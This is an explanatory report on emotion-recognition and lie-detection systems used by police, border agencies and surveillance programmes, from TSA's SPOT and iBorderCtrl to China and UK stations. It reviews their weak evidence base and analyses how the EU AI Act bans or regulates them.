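Police may find emotion recognition useful even if it can't tell a liar from a frightened person. In an interrogation, an officer can show a suspect a rising "tension index", a feature of CM Cross's platform, and tell him it proves he is lying. The suspect may confess because he believes the officer.

Experiments with sham lie detectors suggest that this can work. *The Bogus Pipeline* (Edward Jones and Harold Sigall, 1971) described a procedure in which researchers attach people to an impressive machine and convince them that it can measure their true attitudes. In an early use of the method, white American students expressed more negative views of Black people when attached to the machine than when they answered questions without it. *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Neal Roese and David Jamieson, 1993) pooled 31 studies and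 found that people generally gave fewer socially desirable answers when they thought a machine could expose them.

A fake loyalty detector might therefore get some people to admit that they oppose the government. But the participants in these experiments risked embarrassment, while a dissident may risk prison and so has much more reason to keep lying. The effect also depends on people believing that the machine works, and that belief could fade as they learned how often it was wrong.

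False evidence can also make innocent people confess. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Among students working at a slow pace, 35 per cent signed a confession when there was no witness, and 89 per cent signed when someone falsely claimed to have seen them press the key. A score from a machine may be less persuasive than a witness, and the students had little to lose by signing. But if a score did lead innocent people to confess, an agency that counted every confession as a success would treat their false confessions as evidence that its software worked.

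According to ARTICLE 19, some companies hint that their products can help the police get round protections against self-incrimination. Suspects can't control some physical reactions to a question, such as a faster heartbeat, even if they refuse to answer it.

The software can also supply a pretext. An officer who already suspects someone because of their ethnicity or friends can run the test, cite an unfavourable result and ignore any other. A red segment on a pie chart looks more objective in a file than an officer's impression. This seems to be what the engineer from Xinjiang meant by pre-judgement. Defendants in China have little chance of exposing such reasoning in court. Ryan and colleagues report from official figures that only 418 people were acquitted in 2024 and that the conviction rate was 99.7 per cent.

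Companies and officials both gain from a sale, whether or not the product works. Xinktech's chief executive said that many successful AI companies had started with government work because the government has "pain points, funding, and data". EmoKit claimed a military contract worth 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), ten times the size of its orders in finance and education. China's spending on information technology for public security rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025, according to China Daily figures that Tay cites, though that spending covers far more than emotion recognition. Officials can present a purchase as progress towards national goals for AI. They are also unlikely to discover the product's failures if they investigate only the people it flags.

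A camera may also deter people who think it can read their emotions. Chinese schools provide some of the best evidence of how people behave when emotion recognition is used on them. ARTICLE 19 describes some students who learned that staring straight ahead made the system rate them as attentive, and Chinese academics worried that such systems would teach children to feign interest. At a secondary school in Hangzhou, however, some students stopped taking the software seriously after noticing that it marked attentive classmates as unfocused. Students at a school in Inner Mongolia unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams.

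Research on online surveillance suggests that people also censor what they say. In an experiment for *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some American participants that the government might be monitoring their online activity, then showed them an invented Facebook post about US air strikes. Participants who had seen the reminder and thought such surveillance was justified became less willing to give their opinion when they believed most people disagreed with them. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after the revelations about American surveillance in June 2013. The study measured real behaviour, but it was not a randomised experiment, so other events at the time could have contributed to the drop.

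Neither study tested cameras said to read emotions, and neither took place under a government that jails its critics. Under such a government, the effect could be stronger because the punishment is worse, or weaker because people already censor themselves. If the government mainly wants outward obedience, it may be enough for people to believe the cameras work. But as people control their faces more carefully, the cameras can reveal less about what they think.

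## Use at borders and by police outside China

Audits, court cases and freedom-of-information requests have revealed much about how border agencies and police outside China try to read people's emotions. Most of these agencies were looking for liars or attackers, not dissidents. The largest programme used airport officers instead of software. Like the automated systems that followed, it was based on the premise that people with bad intentions reveal them through fear and strain.

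### Officers who watched for fear

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. By 2012, it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, trained to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) describes the belief that lying has reliable signs as one of the field's most persistent errors.

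The officers worked in pairs and spent less than 30 seconds on an average passenger, adding up points for the signs they saw. A passenger who reached a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If more signs took the total past a second threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no sound evidence that TSA's behaviour detection programme worked, although TSA had spent about $900 million on it since 2007. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined two years of records from 49 airports. Officers picked out about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of those picked out. Grounds for arrest included forged documents,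 drugs, undeclared currency and outstanding warrants. The government forwarded between 50 and 60 cases to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned the results.

Any search for very rare attackers will mostly stop innocent people, so a low arrest rate doesn't prove that SPOT failed. A better test is whether the officers did better than random selection. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees TSA, commissioned this comparison at 43 airports. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on whether "high-risk" meant having forged documents, having a seriously prohibited item or being arrested by the police.

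GAO found that the comparison between passengers selected under SPOT and passengers selected at random was biased in SPOT's favour. Suppose, for illustration, that a search required four points and a call to the police required six. A passenger selected for suspicious behaviour would start the search with at least four points and need at most two more, while a randomly selected passenger might start with none and need all six. Even if the two were equally guilty, the first would be more likely to meet the police and therefore to be arrested. The officers also knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, officers replaced the random procedure with calling out a number, such as "seven", and stopping the seventh passenger.

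The DHS study also reported that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO repeated the analysis with all the referrals, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among low-risk passengers. GAO considered the records too unreliable to support either result.

Officers' referral rates also varied widely, from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work. Five of 25 randomly selected officers told GAO that colleagues at their airport selected people by race, national origin or appearance. GAO did not verify this, and the programme's database had no field for race. But GAO cites a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Security officials there seemed more likely to follow up on passengers chosen for their behaviour than on passengers chosen at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with people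 who looked similar. The researchers concluded that profiling explained most of the original result.

DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It argued that the published research had little bearing on airports, that unpublished research supported the programme, and that officers also assessed what passengers said. GAO replied that the published research included high-stakes lies, such as those in a police interview with an accused murderer, and that officers spoke to passengers only after selecting them. DHS also said that SPOT sent frightened or stressed people for more screening and did not try to identify liars or terrorists. This argument has some force, since a 13-minute search does much less harm than an arrest. But such a search is useful only if frightened passengers are more dangerous than others, and that was in doubt.

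In 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were news articles, opinion pieces, screenshots of medical websites and similar material. Only three sources provided valid evidence, covering eight of the 36 signs. According to GAO, TSA ended the separate programme in fiscal year 2017, abolished the post of behaviour detection officer and moved about 2,660 staff to ordinary screening.

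### Are there signs of lying to find?

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests whether people struggle to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to look for. Software could do better by learning the right signs in the first case, but in the second, even a perfect camera would record few useful signs.

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of 24,483 people. Without special training or equipment, people were right 54 per cent of the time about whether someone was lying, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They judged 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of true statements to be deceptive, so an observer's suspicion multiplies the odds that someone is lying by only about 1.2. Another 2006 review, which GAO cites, found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better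 than others.

The research that GAO reviewed supports the second explanation. The most studied signs, such as fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact, are only weakly related to lying. Experiments suggest that liars move their hands and feet less, although people commonly believe that they move them more.

Microexpressions, which last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second and supposedly appear involuntarily when someone is hiding an emotion, seemed a better target for software. A camera would record one that an officer could easily miss. *Reading Between the Lies* searched 697 expressions for them frame by frame. Participants looked at disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures, and either showed their real reactions or simulated, suppressed or disguised them. Only 2 per cent of the expressions contained a microexpression, and only 22 per cent of the participants produced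 any, according to *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*.

Participants in that experiment had little at stake, but microexpressions were also rare when people had much to lose. Researchers studied televised appeals for the return of missing relatives, half of them made by people later convicted of killing the missing person. They found six microexpressions among the liars and eight among the sincere people, according to *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*.

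The study of future malicious intent reports a more favourable result. In interviews with members of the public as part of a mock crime, brief negative expressions distinguished those who lied about their intentions from those who told the truth. However, these expressions could last up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, at least twice the usual limit. The researchers also tried several time limits, which made them more likely to find a difference by chance.

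Judee Burgoon, who wrote the critique of microexpressions, suggests looking for stiffness instead. Liars who try hard to control themselves may suppress nearly all movement. In two experiments, when participants encountered something connected with the crime, the faces of guilty participants varied less than those of innocent ones. But Burgoon also writes that distress and the prospect of serious consequences make people move less, so an honest traveller afraid of being turned back might freeze too.

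### AVATAR and the traveller's own baseline

Burgoon works at the University of Arizona, where researchers used DHS funding to develop AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time), a kiosk with a computer-generated interviewer on its screen. Depending on the version, its sensors record a traveller's voice, eyes, gestures and posture. Aaron Elkins, one of the researchers, says it can "even tell when you're curling your toes" (San Diego State University, *The Lie-Detecting Security Kiosk of the Future*, 2016).

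In *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues describe two trials at Nogales, on the Arizona-Mexico border. The applicants wanted a permit to use faster border lanes. AVATAR asked them yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had listed every foreign country they had visited in the last five years. In these trials, the software analysed only their voices. It compared each answer with the applicant's normal way of speaking and flagged very large deviations so that an officer could ask more about the topic.

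Suppose an applicant's voice averages 200 hertz and usually varies by about 5 hertz between answers. A system that compared each answer with her usual pitch would flag her if her voice jumped to 220 hertz when she confirmed her address. As with the polygraph, this comparison allows for people who are nervous throughout, but not for an honest applicant whose voice jumps because she has just moved out after a divorce. False flags also accumulate over a long interview, as they do over repeated scans. If each honest answer had an independent 5 per cent chance of being flagged, 64 per cent of honest applicants would be flagged at least once in a 20-question interview.

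The trials produced 258 completed interviews but no accuracy figure, because they were meant to test whether the kiosk was practical. It had trouble with background noise and fast speakers, and some applicants were too tall or too short for it. Accuracy would have been hard to measure anyway, because the applicants had already passed background checks and officers rejected few people at the interview, so there were hardly any known liars to detect. Human officers monitored the pilot interviews, according to Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*.

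Elkins, Derrick and Gariup tested deception more directly in an experiment with EU border guards. They gave some participants a document with false details, sent them through a checkpoint and tried to identify these participants from their voices and eyes. They concluded that software can detect deception robustly if its model is made for the specific context. If they are right, an agency might need new training data for each checkpoint, set of questions and kind of lie. The participants were border guards playing a part, and they would not be detained if caught.

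In December 2013, Frontex, the EU border agency, sponsored a five-day field test of AVATAR at Bucharest airport (University of Arizona, *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport*, 2013). Passengers spoke to the kiosk in their own languages just after leaving their flights, according to *UA-developed avatar is helping to screen new arrivals at Bucharest airport* (2014). Canada's border agency was testing it in 2016. All of these were trials, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik write in *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) that little is known about the outcomes of such pilots.

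### How iBorderCtrl scored an answer

The EU spent €4.5 million on a similar project, iBorderCtrl, which began in 2016 and ended in 2019. It aimed to speed up checks on non-EU citizens at land borders, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would register in advance, and a computer-generated border guard would question them on camera. The system would also check their identity and documents, and a human guard would interview anyone whose answers seemed deceptive.

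The lie detector divides the video of each answer into one-second segments. It describes each segment with 38 numbers for features such as blinks of the left eye, reddening of the face and the direction of head movements. One number represents the person's gender. A neural network turns the 38 numbers into a score for the segment. The software then discards segments with no clear result and averages the remaining scores to get a score for the answer.

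The project called these signals "biomarkers of deceit" and described them as microexpressions. Its camera records 30 frames a second, so the shortest microexpressions would last about one frame. Researchers who study microexpressions typically use cameras that record 200 frames a second.

The system's developers, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, trained and tested it on 32 volunteers, of whom 22 were men and 22 were white Europeans (*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, 2018). Some volunteers played honest travellers. Others received a false identity and a short life story, and packed a suitcase with a fake drug package made of soap powder. Each volunteer answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?"

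The interviews yielded 86,586 examples, which sounds like a lot. But they all came from 32 people, and one second of a person's face is much like the next. To test the system on unfamiliar people, the developers trained it on 30 volunteers and tried it on the remaining two, one honest and one deceptive. They did this nine times. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reproduce the results:

| Test | Accuracy for the honest volunteer | Accuracy for the deceptive volunteer |
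|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 57% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% |
| 6 | 72% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 38% | 100% |
| 9 | 80% | 60% |
| **Average** | **76%** | **74%** |

The averages are fairly good, but the system was almost always wrong about one of the liars and always right about five others. With only nine liars, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for their average runs from 47 to 100 per cent, so the result is consistent with guessing. An earlier version, Silent Talker, detected deception with 43 to 54 per cent accuracy, according to *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026), which applies automated lie detection to job interviews.

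When the same people appeared in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to about 95 per cent and hardly varied. The network had probably learned what these volunteers looked like in their assigned roles, which would not help it classify strangers.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik consider 1,000 travellers, 50 of whom are lying. Even if the published average error rates were right, the system would flag about 37 of the liars and 232 honest people, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

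### Pretend lies and real borders

The volunteers' lies were also unlike a traveller's. Researchers had told them to lie using a life story they had only recently learned, so the network may have detected the effort of remembering it. A smuggler might have practised for weeks, and a refugee using a false name might feel no guilt because she believes the lie protects her family.

The difference between honest volunteers and honest travellers may matter even more, since most people at a border are telling the truth. An honest traveller may be exhausted, struggling with the language or afraid of anyone in uniform. Honest volunteers had no strong reason to be afraid, so the experiment could not measure how often the system would mistake an honest person's fear for guilt (the Othello error).

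Developers have tried to make experiments more realistic. In some of the research behind AVATAR, experimenters offered participants large bonuses for convincing a professional interviewer and deliberately raised their anxiety. Other researchers have used recordings of real trials, treating the verdict and police-verified testimony as the ground truth. The stakes are higher in a real trial, but the verdict reflects whom the court believed, and the court can be wrong.

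A reporter for The Intercept tried iBorderCtrl at the border between Serbia and Hungary in 2019. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the system judged four of the answers false. That share is close to the 24 per cent false positive rate in the volunteer study, though one interview can't establish an error rate. Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept he was worried the system might discriminate by ethnic origin.

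### The case over iBorderCtrl's documents

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency that managed iBorderCtrl's grant for the project's documents, and sued it for refusing full access. The court of first instance ruled partly in his favour on 15 December 2021. By Breyer's account, it allowed the public to see passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. But to protect commercial interests, it let the agency withhold information about iBorderCtrl itself, including its legality, its false positives, the risk of discrimination and what the developers had done to reduce that risk.

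Breyer appealed to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 September 2023 (DeBandt, *Breyer Case*). He lost, according to Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics*. The courts decided only who could see the documents, not whether the lie detector worked or whether a border agency could lawfully use it. But the ruling makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the lie detector works, because it lets the developers withhold the figures needed to do so.

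### Cameras at stations and public events

British agencies had tried emotion and lie detection before iBorderCtrl. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that in 2011 the UK Border Agency tested a system at an immigration desk, meant to detect stress, anxiety and deception from ordinary and thermal images of the face. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, spent three years and £2.4 million testing voice-based lie detection before deciding that the product was not useful.

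A more recent British trial involved train passengers. Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs the track and the largest stations, began testing AI cameras in 2022. The stations included London Euston, London Waterloo, Manchester Piccadilly, Leeds, Reading and Glasgow Central (Railnews, 2024). The wider programme covered trespassing, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about it through a freedom-of-information request and published its findings in *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024).

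Accounts conflict on whether Network Rail's cameras analysed passengers' emotions. The Independent's *AI cameras used to detect train passengers’ emotions without them knowing* reports that Network Rail photographed people at ticket barriers and sent the images to Amazon Rekognition, software that can label emotions. The documents include a proposal to use the analysis to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue". In The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, a spokesperson says the software recorded details such as gender and age range, but that emotions were not analysed. Purple Transform, the consultancy that ran the tests, also says it ruled out emotion detection, according to Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways*.

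Both accounts could be true if Amazon's software returned emotion labels that nobody used. The documents are good evidence that Network Rail considered measuring emotions, but weaker evidence that it measured them. The Press and Journal reports that the part of the trial that recorded passengers' age and gender has ended. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator. The stated purposes of the emotion analysis were commercial and did not concern protest or political opinion.

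VibraImage, which scores aggression and stress from tiny head movements, has been used outside trials to find people who might be dangerous. Besides the Sochi Olympics in Russia, Wright lists a second Olympic Games, a football World Cup and a G7 summit among the events where organisers deployed it. Minkin proposed using the same scores to test people's loyalty to a state, which would be a political use, but this screening is not evidence that anyone has carried out the proposal.

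In January 2021, police in Lucknow, in northern India, announced a plan to protect women by placing cameras where harassment was common. The cameras were meant to recognise distress on women's faces and alert the nearest police station. But a woman may also look distressed because of a bad phone call, and a frightened woman may keep her face still to avoid provoking a man who is following her. An alert could still be worthwhile if officers only came to ask whether she needed help, but the cameras would also give the police a continuous record of who had been where. The announcement is evidence that the police wanted such a system, but not that they used it or that it worked.

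### Emotion scores for online posts

The clearest link to politics is software that analyzes text. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, has bought one such product, ONYX, from the Australian company Fivecast. 404 Media, which obtained internal documents, reports in *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’* that CBP made five purchases between August 2019 and September 2022. The purchases total about $3.4 million.

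ONYX collects a person's posts from large platforms such as Facebook and smaller ones such as Gab, maps their contacts and searches for "risk terms and phrases". Charts in a company document show anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time, and one shows peaks in a target's anger and disgust in early 2020. ONYX infers these emotions from posts rather than biometric data, so it performs sentiment analysis, not emotion recognition.

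Fivecast demonstrated the product on Boogaloo, a far-right American paramilitary movement. The user enters phrases such as "civil war 2", picks an account from the results, collects everything available from it and then traces its connections. Fivecast said it chose the movement only to show how quickly the software works. But a search like this for planned violence can also extend to expressed opinion, because people who discuss a civil war include would-be fighters, frightened opponents of the movement, historians and people making jokes.

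An emotion chart would not separate people who are angry at different targets, because it shows sentiment, not stance. An officer would have to read the posts to find out whom each person was angry at, which would make the chart largely unnecessary.

CBP told 404 Media that it analyses public information about travellers it believes may threaten public safety, national security or lawful trade and travel. DHS, its parent department, said the purposes of such tools include countering terrorism, trafficking and threats to infrastructure. Neither statement mentions political opinion. The purchases show that CBP had access to emotion scoring, but not that officers used it or that a score affected anyone's journey. One of the units that wanted ONYX had earlier gathered information on journalists, which gives some reason for concern about how CBP might use its tools.

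404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* reports that CBP later published documents describing ONYX as support for "tactical targeting, analysis and vetting". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, has also expanded its monitoring. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) describes a five-year, $5.7 million contract, made public that September, for Zignal Labs software that analyses more than eight billion posts a day.

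## What the EU AI Act bans and permits

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, normally bans employers from using software to judge from workers' faces whether they are bored. But it allows police to use software to judge from a suspect's face whether he is lying, if national law permits it and the system meets certain requirements.

The Act bans some uses of AI, sets conditions on others that it classes as high-risk, and requires transparency about a few more. It applies to providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. Companies outside the EU must also comply if their customers use a system's output in the EU. How the Act treats a system depends on whether it counts as emotion recognition, whether a ban applies, whether it appears on the high-risk list, and whether it is used only for national security.

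### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act). Unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the Act does not require biometric data to be capable of identifying anyone. A camera that scores strangers' anger without identifying them therefore counts as an emotion recognition system under the Act.

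Under the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, a system's purpose is the one its provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Tiandy's pulse-measuring camera would probably fall outside the definition if the company sold it as a health monitor, but within it if the company advertised a fast pulse as a sign of fear.

Software can count as emotion recognition under the AI Act even if its vendor avoids the word "emotion". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, for example, include software that detects an "angry attitude". But the distinction between detecting a movement and inferring a feeling still leaves vendors some choice. The AI Act Service Desk, a Commission website that explains the Act, gives the example of a police body camera that analyses gait, posture, movement and face to flag "aggressive posture" and judge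 whether someone is likely to fight. This counts as emotion recognition because the software infers anger. The Service Desk's policing examples seem to leave software that detects raised arms or a "fighting stance" outside the high-risk categories for policing, even though both products could analyse the same footage and alert officers to the same person.

Both examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the examples may change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice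 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Recital 44 in the Act's preamble refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition and lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings. These are three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues set for facial expressions, with only validity missing, and a footnote in the Commission's 2025 guidelines cites their review. A recital explains a law but prohibits nothing by itself, and the legislators turned these doubts into a ban only in work and education.

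### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, cars and video calls, and the ban protects volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. A supermarket may not check whether its cashiers look happy, but this ban does not stop it from using cameras to find customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it has safeguards and does not track its staff.

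The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so employers can't use emotion recognition to prevent theft by staff. They may monitor stress or lapses of concentration in someone who works with dangerous machines, but may not use the results to assess that person's performance. General stress monitoring and software meant to detect burnout remain illegal. Medical use means treatment with certified medical devices, or help for people with particular needs, such as an autistic employee who wants to understand colleagues' emotions.

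Schools may not use emotion recognition to measure pupils' interest or attention, as some Chinese schools have done. Schools may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but not to infer anxiety.

The ban could also apply to loyalty tests inside organisations. In the EU, the Hefei institute's trial on its own researchers would probably have been illegal emotion recognition at work, because the Commission's definition of a workplace covers tasks people do for an employer or an organisation they are affiliated to. It is less clear whether the ban would protect ordinary party members at an evening meeting, who are affiliated to the party but not obviously at work.

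Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers lie detectors at work. The ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban. The Commission thinks the ban covers both emotions and intentions. The narrower interpretation would help an employer who wanted software to identify staff planning to leak documents, though such software might still break the ban if it worked by detecting fear.

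Most people whom police or border guards want to assess are neither at work nor at school. Cameras used to detect aggression at a stadium will also record the security staff, but the Commission considers this acceptable if the system isn't aimed at them and its operator protects them from any ill effects.

### The ban on inferring political opinions

Article 5(1)(g) is the closest the Act comes to a ban on detecting dissent. It prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, race, sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission explains that such systems can extract sensitive information without a person's knowledge and lead to discrimination. The ban applies regardless of a system's accuracy, so it would cover Kosinski's method of predicting political orientation from photographs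 if someone sold it for that purpose, and probably also Minkin's proposed test of loyalty to a state.

This rule applies only to systems that categorise people individually. Software that estimated that 30 per cent of a crowd opposed the speaker, without classifying anyone in it, would not seem to break the rule.

The wording on law enforcement is harder to interpret. Under the Act, the ban "does not cover any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The second phrase could be read as letting police use software to sort people by their supposed political opinions, in which case the ban would not bind the authorities with the most power to punish dissent. The whole exception could also be read as covering only the organisation of data collections, such as sorting images by hair or eye colour, which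 is the example in Recital 30.

The narrow reading is more convincing. The Commission describes an exception for lawfully acquired data sets and mentions law enforcement only as an example of where people may use them. If the legislators had wanted to exempt the police from the whole ban, they could have said so in much simpler terms. But no court appears to have ruled on the question, and a police force could still argue for the broad reading.

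Police could also arrive at the same label without a system that infers political opinions. Suppose software classifies a man on a police camera as angry during a minister's speech, and an officer writes "hostile to the government" in his file. Because the software inferred only an emotion and the officer inferred the opinion, the Act would probably treat the system as high-risk instead of banning it.

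Moving the last step into a second program would be a harder way for a developer to avoid the rules. The European Commission proposes that, for high-risk classification, linked components be treated as a single system if their combined output influences a decision about a person. In one example from the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, an AI program combined with a simple rule-based one is high-risk, although neither would be on its own. It would be odd if splitting up a system this way avoided a ban when it doesn't avoid high-risk status.

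### The ban on predicting crime from profiling

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality. Profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour, and scoring a person's emotions almost certainly qualifies. A camera that used only people's faces to predict who would attack an official would therefore be illegal. Lianxin's camera for assessing personality and criminal risk would probably be illegal too.

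The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, police who had found explosives in a man's garage could use software to help assess his involvement in a plot. The AI Act Service Desk treats a tool that estimates whether young suspects will reoffend as high-risk, not banned, because police use it after they have detained the suspects and verifiable facts link them to a crime. That reasoning would be circular if police had detained someone because a camera had flagged him as angry, since the detention would add no independent fact.

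The body camera used to judge whether someone is about to fight comes close to falling under the ban on predicting crime, since starting a fight can be a crime. The Commission classes the camera as high-risk emotion recognition and does not discuss the ban in that example. It may see a warning about an imminent fight as different from a forecast of someone's future offences, but the Act doesn't make that distinction explicitly.

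The Act's ban on predicting crimes would not cover software that predicted who would join a lawful protest, because doing so is not a crime. Such software could still break the ban on inferring political opinions if it relied on biometric data.

### High-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Three entries apply directly to emotion recognition and lie detection:

| Entry | Systems covered | Example in the draft guidelines |
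|---|---|---|
| 1(c) | Emotion recognition by any user | Concert cameras that direct security staff to parts of the audience that seem aggressive |
| 6(b) | Polygraphs and similar tools for law enforcement | Software that uses microexpressions to judge answers in an interrogation |
| 7(a) | Polygraphs and similar tools for migration, asylum and border authorities | Software that gives a guard a credibility indicator during an interview |

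The draft also classifies software that tracks a suspect's eyes and pupils during questioning as high-risk. Software that transcribes an interview and marks changes in the speaker's pitch or pace is not a polygraph if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, but the AI Act Service Desk warns that it could still count as emotion recognition. An officer could treat each mark as a sign of lying, whatever the manufacturer intended.

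A provider can't avoid high-risk status by having an officer make the final decision. The European Commission treats human oversight as one of the conditions for using a high-risk system, so it can't be a reason to exempt one. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as removing noise from a recording, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

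The Act classes these tools as high-risk only where other EU or national law permits their use. Being on the high-risk list therefore does not make a tool legal, and a country that forbids police lie detectors can keep that rule.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Public authorities must assess how using such a system could affect people's rights. Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, are the only systems in Annex III that an outside body may have to check for compliance before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, creates a separate category for bodies that want to assess emotion recognition.

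How much these requirements will achieve depends on what assessors count as accuracy. The Act does not specify the ground truth against which providers must measure it. If the technical standards allow providers to use observers' labels, a system could pass without anyone having tested whether it detects anger or lying in the people the police will question.

### Telling people that a system is reading their emotions

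Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that deployers must tell people how the system operates. This rule does not require them to give their reasons for using it, though data protection law may.

The duty does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, if there are suitable safeguards for other people's rights. A concert organiser who uses cameras to find aggressive fans must tell the audience, but police who film the same crowd to prevent violence may not have to.

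This exception has a practical reason, since a suspect who knows about hidden surveillance may change his behaviour. But people can hardly challenge an emotion score they don't know about. Secrecy would be especially harmful at a protest, where a false label could affect how officers treat someone who has committed no crime.

### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act, including its bans and high-risk requirements. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation, so it also covers a private contractor that runs such a system for an intelligence service.

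The Act's exclusion for national security applies only when a system is used exclusively for that purpose. Recital 24 confirms that a system built for national security comes under the Act when someone uses it for law enforcement. The Act would therefore apply if an intelligence service lent its system to police investigating burglaries. A police force also can't exempt all its cameras on the grounds that terrorism threatens national security.

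Still, the exclusion leaves a large gap in the rules on detecting dissent. Domestic intelligence services have more reason than most authorities to look for political opinions that people keep to themselves. If a government treats its opponents as a threat to national security, the Act does not stop these services from using cameras to look for them.

### When the rules apply

The rules take effect in stages:

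| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Enforcement of the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to inform people |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | Requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Act's requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. As of December 2026, a police force in the EU can therefore use microexpression software in interrogations without meeting these requirements, if national and data protection law permit it.

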